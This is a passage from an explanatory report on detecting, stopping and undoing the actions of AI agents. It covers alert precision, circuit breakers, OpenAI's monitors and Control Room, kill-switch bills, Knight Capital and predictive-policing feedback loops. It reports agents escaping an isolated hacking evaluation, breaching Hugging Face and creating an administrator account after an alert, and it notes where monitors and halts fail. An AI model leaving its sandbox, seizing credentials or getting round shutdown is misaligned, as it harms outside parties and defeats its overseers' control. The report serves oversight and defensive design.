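| Stop, *θ* = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn, *θ* = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevented nearly all unsafe runs but also reduced the number of completed tasks by more than four-fifths. Warning the agent preserved most of the completed tasks, but the agent could ignore the warning, and one run in seven was still unsafe.

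The researchers also tested ProbGuard on Apollo, an autonomous driving system that doesn't use a language model. In all seven scenarios, ProbGuard gave a warning before the car collided or broke a traffic law. At *θ* = 0.7, the average warning time was up to 38.66 seconds, but ProbGuard also flagged every safe scenario in a separate test. The false alarm rate fell to 75% at *θ* = 0.5 and zero at *θ* = 0.3. At *θ* = 0.3, warnings came up to 15.84 seconds ahead, but in three of the seven scenarios they came less than a second ahead. One came 0.01 seconds ahead, less than the roughly 0.1 seconds ProbGuard needed to calculate it.

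Thirty runs are also too few for a formal guarantee. To be 95% confident that a forecast is within 10 percentage points of the true probability, the researchers would have needed at least 185 runs for driving, and between 530 and about 100,000 for household tasks. Even then, the guarantee would not cover errors caused by a poor choice of facts.

### False alarms when harm is rare

Suppose an operator's agents take one million actions a day, ten of which are harmful. A detector catches 99% of harmful actions and has a false alarm rate of 0.1%. On average, it catches 9.9 of the ten and wrongly flags about 1,000 of the other 999,990. If *p* is the share of actions that are harmful, *s* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the false alarm rate, then

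chance that an alert is correct = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

About 1% of alerts would be true. At five minutes per alert, reviewers would need 84 hours a day to find the ten harmful actions. Catching every harmful action would add only 0.1 true alerts a day, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would remove 900 false ones.

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% is optimistic, since AEGIS's rate of 1.2% would mean 12,000 false alarms a day. Precision figures from balanced benchmarks also don't carry over to real use, where anomalies are usually much rarer. When half the runs were anomalous, 82.9% of the alerts from Liu and colleagues' trained model were correct. If this means the model flagged about 17% of normal runs, about 5% of its alerts would be correct in a deployment where only 1% of runs were anomalous.

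One remedy is to group alerts by run. Suppose the million actions come from 10,000 runs of 100 actions each, and the ten harmful ones occur in two runs, five in each. If false alarms are scattered at random, grouping alone hardly helps, because they still affect about 950 runs. If they cluster, for example because an odd but harmless script sets off 20 alerts in each affected run, the 1,000 false alarms fall in only 50 runs.

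Requiring three alerts in the same run has a much larger effect. If false alarms were scattered randomly, only one or two harmless runs a day would reach three alerts, and both harmful runs almost certainly would. Considerably more harmless runs would reach three if the false alarms were clustered. The rule also misses any run with a single harmful action, such as the deletion at PocketOS, so an operator would still want an immediate alert for irreversible actions.

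The operator can also add a second check that examines only the flagged actions. If the first check raises about 10 true alerts and 1,000 false ones, and the second confirms 90% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones, about 9 true and 50 false alerts remain, so 15% are correct. This depends on the two checks making different mistakes. If both checks wrongly flag the same maintenance scripts, and the second confirms half of the false alerts, 500 false alerts remain.

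OpenAI uses several checks in succession, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Small classifiers examine a model's internal activity and flag as many possible problems as they can, even if this causes false alarms. A language model then reviews the flagged activity, and an investigative agent looks more closely at what remains suspicious. OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the classifiers passed. Three real problems in this sample, for example, would suggest that the classifiers had missed about 60. Activity from the company's internal coding agents and most advanced training runs goes directly to the reviewer.

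A low alert rate is possible in practice. Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, reports that OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents examined tens of millions of runs in five months. About 1,000 runs, or at most about one in 10,000, triggered moderate alerts. Many of these came from deliberate tests, and no run triggered the most severe kind of alert. The alert rate is weak evidence about what the monitor missed, and SecurityBrief New Zealand notes that OpenAI could not yet measure missed cases confidently in real traffic.

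### The July 2026 incident

Alerts also have to arrive in time, and someone has to act on them. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in an environment meant to be isolated. During the testing, agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The main events, with times in UTC, come from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

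| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A tool alerts OpenAI to network scanning in its research environment. Responders trace it to the hacking evaluation, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, another alert leads responders to signs of administrator-level compromise in an internal service. They take it offline. |
| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resume. |
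| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain internal data from Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 13 July | The last recorded agent activity against Hugging Face takes place. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion that it detected earlier that week. |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A tool alerts OpenAI to unusual calls related to accounts and permissions. |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the evaluation runs. |
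| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion. |

OpenAI's alert on 19 July came just over eight days after the first confirmed disclosure of Hugging Face's data. Later activity against OpenAI's own systems triggered the alert, and the company connected that activity to the intrusion at Hugging Face only after further investigation. Another five and a half hours passed before responders began stopping the runs, and during that time an agent created a new administrator account.

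The tools had raised alerts in June and early July, but staff did not treat them as a reason to end the evaluations. Network scanning is easy to dismiss when an agent's assigned task is hacking, because it looks like part of the task. A connection to an outside server would have been a better signal in a run with no permitted internet access, since such a run normally makes none. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

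Hugging Face detected the intrusion by using a language model to sort security alerts and then looking for connections between them. The agents' call rate was one possible clue. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that 44% of the agents' actions happened on a single day, followed by 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. But the agents worked from many short-lived sandboxes, so grouping alerts by session might have split the attack into small, unremarkable pieces. Grouping them by the credential used or the system attacked would probably have worked better.

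The intrusion ran over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that serious signals reach a responder within minutes on any day.

At the time, OpenAI's monitoring of agents' reasoning focused on internal coding, and research evaluations received less attention. By November, the company was monitoring all internal deployments of its frontier models that use tools, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It then replayed the July activity through the expanded system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in this replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the breach at Hugging Face.

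OpenAI built that system knowing what had happened in July, so the replay is a fairly easy test. A new incident in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the live internet, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

Eighteen minutes is fast enough to interrupt an intrusion that takes days, but too slow to stop the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds. OpenAI's customer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, warns that the company's monitor reviews actions asynchronously, so an action may be complete before the monitor flags it, and stopping the agent will not undo it. OpenAI therefore advises customers to keep requiring human approval for consequential actions.

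## Stopping a running system and undoing its effects

An alert is of little use if nobody can stop the agent. In OpenAI's September incident, a person was reviewing the alert within 18 minutes, but the training run did not stop automatically, though the company had expected it to. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that this caused confusion about whether the run should have stopped, and that staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

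### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a control that halts activity automatically when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. The name comes from the electrical device that cuts the current when too much flows. In software, it usually sits between an agent and a tool, and it has three states:

- **Closed:** Calls pass through to the tool, and the breaker records whether each one succeeds.
- **Open:** The breaker rejects every call immediately, without contacting the tool.
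- **Half-open:** After a waiting period, the breaker lets one trial call through. If the call succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the breaker opens again for another waiting period.

A breaker's threshold has to allow for occasional failures. Suppose a healthy tool fails on 5% of calls, and the failures are independent. A breaker that opens after two failures in ten calls has an 8.6% chance of opening on any given ten calls. With a threshold of five failures, the chance falls to about 1 in 16,000, but the breaker lets more failed calls through before it opens.

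For example, a shop's agent tries to charge a customer $80. The payment tool is down for ten minutes, and the agent tries again every two seconds. The breaker opens after five failures, waits one minute before its first trial call, and doubles the wait after each failed trial, up to five minutes.

| Time | State | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00–0:08 | Closed | Five calls fail, and the breaker opens |
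| 1:08 | Half-open | The trial call fails, so the breaker waits two minutes |
| 3:08 | Half-open | The trial call fails, so the breaker waits four minutes |
| 7:08 | Half-open | The trial call fails, so the breaker waits five minutes |
| 12:08 | Half-open | The trial call succeeds, and the breaker closes |

The tool receives nine calls. Without the breaker, it would have received 300 during the outage alone, which might have slowed its recovery. But the breaker delays the payment by about two minutes.

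The breaker doesn't prevent double charging. An error message may mean that the payment company charged the card but its reply got lost. If that happened on every failed call, the customer would pay $720 for an $80 order. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same across retries so that the payment company treats them all as one payment. The program that runs the agent should create the key from the order number, because if the model makes up a new key for each attempt, the payment company will treat the retries as separate payments.

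An agent may also respond to an open breaker by looking for another way to pay. One breaker should therefore cover every tool that can make the same payment. It should ignore errors such as "card declined", which come from a tool that is working properly. Otherwise, five customers with expired cards could block payments for everyone.

A breaker can also monitor refunds per hour, files deleted or money spent, but it shouldn't reset itself after tripping on one of these measures. If an agent has issued 400 refunds in an hour, a trial refund will succeed because the refund tool was never broken. A person needs to find out why the agent issued so many before closing the breaker.

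### What a full halt has to cover

Cutting off one tool leaves the agent free to use the others. Stopping the agent entirely requires more than ending its program.

| Part | How to stop it | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's process | End the program and disable automatic restarts | The hosting software restarts the agent, as it would after a crash |
| Credentials | Revoke access tokens and end open sessions | A background script keeps using a valid token |
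| Network access | Block the agent's connections at the firewall or proxy | An upload already in progress finishes |
| Link to the model | Refuse the agent's requests for model output | The agent keeps choosing new actions |
| Copies | Stop sub-agents, scheduled jobs and copies on other machines | A sub-agent continues the task |
| Instructions already sent | Cancel queued emails, payments and jobs in other systems | A bank makes a transfer hours after the agent has stopped |

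Instructions an agent has already sent are easy to forget because other systems can carry them out after the agent stops. If an agent schedules 2,000 supplier payments for midnight and the operator stops the agent at 11 p.m., the bank will still make all 2,000 payments unless someone cancels them.

Operators need to keep a record of what each agent has started and which credentials it holds, and to update that record during the halt. In the July 2026 incident, an agent created a new administrator account after the alert that led responders to stop the runs. A list of credentials from the time of the alert would not have included that account. The halt mechanism needs to run under an account the agent can't reach, since an agent with administrator rights could otherwise turn it off.

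Stopping an agent abruptly can itself cause damage. An agent that is moving records between two databases may leave half of them in each, and one that controls a pump may leave it running. The operator has to define a safe stop for each task in advance, such as finishing the current record or handing the pump to a simple fixed controller. The operator should also copy the agent's logs and context for investigators before deleting the sandbox.

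### OpenAI's Control Room

On 9 November 2026, OpenAI announced a central system for stopping models on its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that it halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, a figure OpenAI repeated nine days later in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how the system works:

1. When a researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment, its code requests a job ID from Control Room. Any job that involves agents also needs an approved safety case, a documented argument that it is safe to run.
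2. The job sends this ID with every request to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. To stop the job, a monitoring system sends its ID to Control Room, which records the job as terminated. Inference engines then refuse its requests.

The delay comes from a cache of recent authorisations, which saves the engines from checking every request with Control Room. An engine can therefore briefly use an out-of-date authorisation. OpenAI is working to eliminate the delay.

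OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because researchers write the code for individual jobs and change it often. A faulty job might keep running after being told to stop, but it can't produce model output without an engine. If Control Room itself goes down, the engines reject all requests. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that at launch this fail-closed rule applied only to research on frontier models, with the rest due to follow within days. OpenAI also searches continually for models started outside the system.

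Control Room cuts the link to the model, but a full halt has to cover other parts too. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the job's own program may keep running. If an agent had already started a script to upload files, the script could continue without any further model output. CIOL also notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures on how often false alarms stop jobs.

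The 35 seconds begin only once Control Room receives the order. An agent that acts every five seconds could take seven more steps in that time. In September, most of the delay came before anyone stopped the run. Control Room would help with a similar incident if the monitoring system sent the order itself, but much less if staff first had to agree whether to stop.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

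On 1 August 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost control of its automated trading system for about 45 minutes. The system was conventional software that followed fixed rules, not modern AI, but it acted faster than people could respond, and Knight had no adequate way to stop it. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settlement order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings.

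Knight's system split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to stock exchanges. Its servers still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg.

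In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the system's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. Orders with this setting activated Power Peg on the eighth server, which kept sending child orders after the parent orders were complete.

The system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving over 397 million shares. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own. It lost over $460 million, or about $10 million per minute of trading.

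Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned the trading system and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

The SEC found that Knight lacked several basic controls:

- Nothing compared the orders leaving the system with those entering it, so no control noticed that 212 orders had become millions.
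- Knight had no procedure for halting the system when it behaved abnormally.
- The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected this limit to anything that could block orders.
- The main risk monitor depended on people watching it. It sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure, did not display the limits, and fell behind during heavy trading.
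- Staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

The unwanted positions grew to more than 3,000 times the account's $2 million limit. At their average rate of growth over the 45 minutes, they would have reached that limit in about one second. A circuit breaker connected to the limit could have stopped the trading almost immediately. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for this system.

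Staff tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the problem worse. Disconnecting the system first would have given them time to discover that the fault was in the older version.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under its 2010 market access rule. The rule requires brokers to have controls designed to block erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset financial limits.

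### Undoing the effects

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state, and restoring it discards all later changes. The operator needs the last checkpoint before the first harmful action, which may be much older than the last one before the alert. Suppose a company saves its customer database every hour. An agent begins to corrupt addresses at 10:20, and someone notices at 14:05. The 14:00 copy contains the corrupted addresses, so the company has to restore the 10:00 copy.

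Restoring the 10:00 copy also erases four hours of other people's work. If the database keeps a log of every change, the company can restore that copy and then replay the log without the agent's changes. To make this possible, the log has to record which changes the agent made, which is easier if the agent has its own identity. Even then, someone may have used a corrupted address at noon to print a shipping label, so staff have to check later work that relied on the agent's changes.

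The agent's context may need restoring as well. If the agent went wrong because it read an attacker's email, restarting it with the same context would leave the attacker's instructions in place.

Restoring a checkpoint can't reverse effects in someone else's system. For those, the operator can use a compensating transaction, a new action that offsets an earlier one. Suppose an agent charges a customer's card, reserves an item and books a courier, all by mistake. A recovery program cancels the courier, releases the item and refunds the card, working backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones. It needs its own credentials, since the halt has revoked the agent's. It also needs to record each step and reuse the same idempotency key when it retries a step, or the customer may get two refunds.

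Compensation rarely restores exactly what was there before. After a refund, the payment company may keep its fee, and another shopper may have seen that the item was sold out and gone elsewhere. Operators can also roll back a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025, but a rollback doesn't change the answers people already received from the withdrawn version.

When an agent deletes data, recovery depends on backups it couldn't reach, such as the off-site ones Railway kept. Operators should therefore keep backups in a separate account and make sure that no credential available to the agent can delete them. They also need to practise restoring them, because otherwise they might not notice that a backup has been failing for three months until they need it.

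Some actions can't be undone at all. No one can make a recipient forget confidential data, and a broker can't return shares to the market at the price it paid. An operator can require approval for such actions or delay them. Railway's 48-hour wait before a deletion takes effect is one such delay, and an email system could similarly hold an agent's messages for a while before sending them. The delay works only if it is longer than the time needed to detect the problem, decide what to do and stop the agent:

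delay > *t*(detect) + *t*(decide) + *t*(halt)

In OpenAI's September incident, the alert took 15 minutes and the review began three minutes later. With an immediate decision and a 35-second halt, a 20-minute delay would have been enough. The actual response would have required a delay of nearly three hours, which is acceptable for a monthly invoice but not for a reply to a customer in a live chat.

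### Laws on stopping AI systems

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can intervene or interrupt them through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. The article is already law but doesn't apply yet. US lawmakers have proposed shutdown rules for the most powerful models, but none has become law.

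| Measure | Who could decide on a stop | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The people overseeing a high-risk system | In law; applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the use |
| AI Kill Switch Act, US House | The company or the Department of Homeland Security | In committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act, US Senate | The company | Fast-track attempt blocked in September |
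| California's proposals | State officials, in an emergency | Legislation drafted but not passed |

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face breach. The bill would initially cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Operators would have to be able to stop the model's output, cut off users, suspend individual accounts and shut the system down.

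The Department of Homeland Security could order such steps after a "covered incident", which includes unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. It also includes sabotaging a shutdown instruction or hiding actions from a monitor, even if nobody has yet been harmed. The order must be proportionate to the incident, and a company that defied it could be fined up to $20 million a day.

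The bill might not have covered the breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that a covered incident must occur outside structured testing, but that the breach began in a test of an unreleased OpenAI model. On 26 November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

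Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require advanced models to have a kill switch, but would let the companies decide when to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul objected. A week later, Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a bill with the same name in the House.

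In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials and outside experts to study a kill switch, among other measures. His executive order did not require companies to build one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully.

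The resulting recommendations, published in November, would let state officials order an immediate halt on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and that a developer could ask a court to suspend the order. On 23 November, Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). The state does not yet have this power, because legislators do not return until 7 December.

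### The dispute over mandatory shutdown

Supporters of a legal duty argue that the ability to stop a dangerous model is too important to leave to each company. A company loses revenue and customers when it shuts down a popular model, so it has a reason to wait. It may also wrongly believe that its shutdown mechanism works, as OpenAI apparently did in September. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California's experts want large developers to demonstrate that they can shut down their models. Such demonstrations could expose faulty mechanisms before an emergency.

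Critics doubt that shutdown is feasible. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point says in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that AI now runs on phones, laptops and data centres, and that someone would have to find all of it before shutting it down. This is a serious problem for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot control the copies. It matters less for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, where the developer can stop every user at once by refusing requests. The House bill mainly targets these hosted models and would not create a universal off switch.

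Proposals also differ on who should have the authority. Kennedy wants companies, not "any government", to control the switch, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026). That protects companies from mistaken or politically motivated orders, but it provides no remedy if a company refuses to act. Under the House bill, a company could ask the department to reconsider, and later go to court, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. Paul objected that Kennedy's mandate was too broad, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for software that analyses prescriptions.

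Shutting down a widely used model would also disrupt the services that depend on it. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that companies' workflows could fail overnight, and that a shutdown switch used too readily could cause economic harm. To limit the disruption, the House bill would require the department to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version. The department would also have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure. An earlier version would help a hospital or a bank only if its staff had already checked that their systems work with it.

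## When a model's decisions choose its future training data

Alerts and stop mechanisms depend on someone noticing that something is wrong. When developers retrain a model on records that its own decisions helped create, errors may show no visible sign, because the new records agree with the model. Predictive policing, in which software forecasts crime to direct police patrols, is a well-studied example.

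Selective observation, in which a system's decisions determine which outcomes get recorded, drives what Pagan and colleagues call the ML model loop. For example, officers who spend a day in one neighbourhood will find drug deals there and miss those across town. The records will then show more crime in the first neighbourhood, whether or not there was more.

PredPol, once the most widely used predictive policing software in the US, adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give its formula for the predicted crime rate in an area at time *t*:

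*λ*(*t*) = *μ* + Σ *θω*e^(−*ω*(*t* − *t*ᵢ))

Here *μ* is the area's background rate, and the sum covers every earlier recorded incident, at times *t*ᵢ. Each incident raises the forecast by an amount that depends on *θ* and fades at a speed set by *ω*. The formula uses recorded incidents, so an area where nobody records crime looks safe. Seismologists don't have this problem. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) quotes a remark that for earthquakes "you have seismographs everywhere".

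### Drug crime in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested PredPol's published algorithm on drug crime records from Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without police data, they combined a national health survey with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two clusters of mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods than elsewhere.

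The researchers ran the algorithm for each day of 2011 and recorded which areas it selected for extra patrols. It kept selecting areas that were already over-represented in police records. Black residents would have been targeted by police at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal. In a segregated city, location is correlated with race, so the algorithm could produce this disparity without using race as an input. PredPol's founders had described it as race-neutral because it used only the type, place and time of past crimes.

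This first test involved no feedback, since the simulated patrols didn't change the records. The algorithm had only reproduced an existing bias. Lum and Isaac then assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those incidents to the data for later forecasts. The predicted gap between targeted areas and the rest grew much larger than in the first test.

The Markup (2021), an investigative technology news organisation, points out that this study did not use PredPol's predictions. Other critics objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime and that people don't always use drugs at home. Lum and Isaac responded in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. They had chosen drug crime because health surveys offer an independent measure of it. They also argued that the feedback result doesn't depend on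 their map of drug use, because even accurate starting data would become unrepresentative once extra patrols found extra crime. This is a good argument that a loop can form, but the loop's strength depends on the 20% figure, which they assumed rather than measured.

### An urn with two neighbourhoods

Ensign and colleagues reduced the problem to one officer and two areas, A and B. They used a Pólya urn, a standard model in probability theory in which drawing a colour makes that colour more likely to come up again:

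1. The urn starts with *n*_A red balls and *n*_B black balls, which represent past incidents in A and B.
2. Each day, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back. The officer goes to A if the ball is red and to B if it is black.
3. If the officer finds a crime, a new ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

The share of red balls is both the model's estimate of A's share of the crime and the chance that the officer goes to A. Ideally, an area with 40% of the crime would get 40% of the patrols.

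Suppose the two areas have the same crime rate, but 60% of the balls are red. The officer goes to A on about 60% of days and so finds about 60% of new incidents there. These match the existing estimate, and nothing pulls it back towards 50%. Over time, the share of red balls settles at a random value *x* drawn from the distribution Beta(*n*_A, *n*_B), whose density is proportional to

*x*^(*n*_A − 1) × (1 − *x*)^(*n*_B − 1)

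The crime rate doesn't appear in this expression. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share between 0 and 100% is equally likely. If it starts with many balls, the final share stays close to the initial one. The two Oakland areas with the most drug records had 609 and 379 incidents. An urn that started with those numbers would settle at about 62% for the first area, give or take 3 percentage points, even if the two areas had the same crime rate.

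Now suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If patrols are split evenly, 52.4% of new incidents come from B, which matches B's share of the crime. But when B gets 52.4% of the patrols, it produces 54.8% of the new incidents. B's share of new incidents always exceeds its share of patrols, so its share of patrols keeps growing. Ensign and colleagues proved that in the limit, B gets every patrol.

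The system may take a very long time to get near that limit. In this urn, A's count grows roughly as B's count raised to the power 10/11. If the areas start with equal counts, and chance is ignored, B's count has to grow by a factor of about 31 billion (9¹¹) before B gets 90% of patrols. Patrols shift toward B faster when crime rates differ more, or when the model discards old records and so gives new ones more weight.

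The researchers' simulations included both conditions, with an estimated 3.69 drug incidents a day in the first Oakland area and 2.82 in the second, and a 1% chance of removing each ball per round. Over 1,000 simulated days, the urn moved towards sending every patrol to the first area, although that area had 56.7% of the estimated crime. The same happened when they compared the first area with one chosen at random. Police had recorded 87 times as many incidents in the first area as in the random one (609 against 7), but its estimated drug use was only 1.6 times as high.

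### Adding residents' reports

Police also learn about crimes from the public. Ensign and colleagues call these crimes "reported incidents" and the ones officers find on patrol "discovered incidents". A resident can report a burglary no matter where officers are patrolling, so reports give the model some information that doesn't depend on its own decisions.

Let *r*_A and *r*_B be the rates of reported incidents in the two areas, and *d*_A and *d*_B the rates at which a visiting officer discovers incidents. The model gives reports a weight of *w*_r and discoveries a weight of *w*_d, which add up to 1. The system settles when A's share of new records equals its share *x* of patrols:

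*x* = (*w*_r*r*_A + *w*_d*d*_A*x*) / (*w*_r(*r*_A + *r*_B) + *w*_d*d*_A*x* + *w*_d*d*_B(1 − *x*))

If B has the higher discovery rate, the solution is

*x*\* = (1 + *κ*)/2 − √(((1 + *κ*)/2)² − *λ*\**κ*)

Here *x*\* is A's long-run share of patrols, and *λ*\* = *r*_A/(*r*_A + *r*_B) is A's share of reported incidents. The ratio *κ* = *w*_r(*r*_A + *r*_B)/(*w*_d(*d*_B − *d*_A)) is the total weight of reports divided by the weighted difference between the discovery rates. When *κ* is large, *x*\* is close to *λ*\*.

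For Oakland, let A be the area with 2.82 incidents a day and B the one with 3.69, and assume that both reports and discoveries match these rates. With equal weights, *κ* is 6.51/0.87, or about 7.48, and *λ*\* is 2.82/6.51, or about 0.433. The formula gives *x*\* ≈ 0.401, so B gets about 60% of patrols instead of 56.7%. Other weights give quite different results:

| Weight on residents' reports | B's long-run share of patrols |
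|---|---|
| 100% | 56.7% |
| 90% | 57.0% |
| 50% | 59.9% |
| 10% | 77.6% |
| 0% | 100% |

How much patrols distort the records therefore depends heavily on the type of crime. Victims usually report a stolen car, but drug sales may go unreported by the public, so most records of them come from police activity. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), about 80% of crime reports come from victims or witnesses and about 6% from police at the scene. If the public's reports are accurate, the urn model predicts that patrols will distort the records of crimes like car theft only slightly.

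### Filtering the discovered incidents

Ensign and colleagues propose a filter that discards a larger fraction of the incidents discovered in heavily patrolled areas. With two areas, A and B, the filter keeps each incident discovered in A with a probability equal to B's current share of patrols, and each incident discovered in B with a probability equal to A's share.

Suppose A gets 900 of 1,000 patrols and B gets 100, with crime rates of 10% and 11%. Officers discover about 90 incidents in A and 11 in B. The filter keeps 10% of A's incidents, or 9, and 90% of B's, or 9.9. The ratio of 9.9 to 9 is the same as the ratio of the crime rates. This works for any division of patrols, because if *s* is A's share, the expected numbers kept per patrol are

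- *s* × *λ*_A × (1 − *s*) for A
- (1 − *s*) × *λ*_B × *s* for B

where *λ*_A and *λ*_B are now the crime rates. The factor *s*(1 − *s*) appears in both and cancels out.

Residents' reports don't depend on patrols, so they don't go through the filter. But in the original urn, the area the officer visits adds both discoveries and reports, while the other area adds only reports, at their reduced weight. The researchers therefore count reports from the unvisited area at full weight.

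With these changes, the simulated urns settled close to the correct shares, both with and without reports. The researchers also put the filter in front of PredPol without altering the software. They ran 300 one-year simulations in which PredPol trained on the previous 180 days of incidents. Its predictions varied wildly between runs and did not settle at the correct share until the filter was added, after which they fluctuated around that share, though still with considerable noise.

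Some of that noise may come from discarding data. The filter in the example above keeps about 19 of 101 incidents. An alternative is to keep every record but give less weight to those from heavily patrolled areas. Neither method can correct the estimate for an area that officers never visit, because it has no discoveries to keep or reweight.

*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) simulated a policing loop in which the police found 80% to 100% of incidents in predicted hot spots and 20% to 50% elsewhere. Its measure of how unevenly the system treated districts rose from 0.7% to 21.5%, averaged over 105 combinations of settings. The discovery rate outside hot spots explained 69% of the variation in the results, and the rate inside them about 5%. *FairSense* suggests sending some patrols to areas the model hasn't selected. Those patrols would also produce the records that Ensign and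 colleagues' filter needs.

### When reports are biased

The filter assumes that discoveries and reports both track the true crime rate. Ensign and colleagues call this one of their most crucial assumptions and acknowledge that considerable evidence contradicts it. Suppose A and B have the same number of burglaries, but residents report half of them in A and a quarter in B. No adjustment for patrols will reveal that the numbers are equal.

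People may avoid reporting crimes because they distrust the police, and the police may decline to record what people report. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* cites Kensington, where middle-class residents were more likely to report crimes and have the police record them. The police tended to reject reports from white working-class residents, and racially mixed communities were less willing to report crimes.

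Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, started with synthetic crime data for Bogotá. They removed some crimes to match each district's reporting rate, then trained two kinds of forecasting model on the rest. Both predicted too few hot spots in districts with low reporting rates, whatever the actual level of crime. This error leads to too little policing in those districts, so victims who already get less help may also get fewer patrols.

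Gaps in crime records are hard to detect from the records alone. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) describes a method that compares each area's reporting profile with those of areas that have similar crime patterns. An unusual profile gives auditors a reason to investigate, but it doesn't measure how much crime is missing.

### The Los Angeles trial

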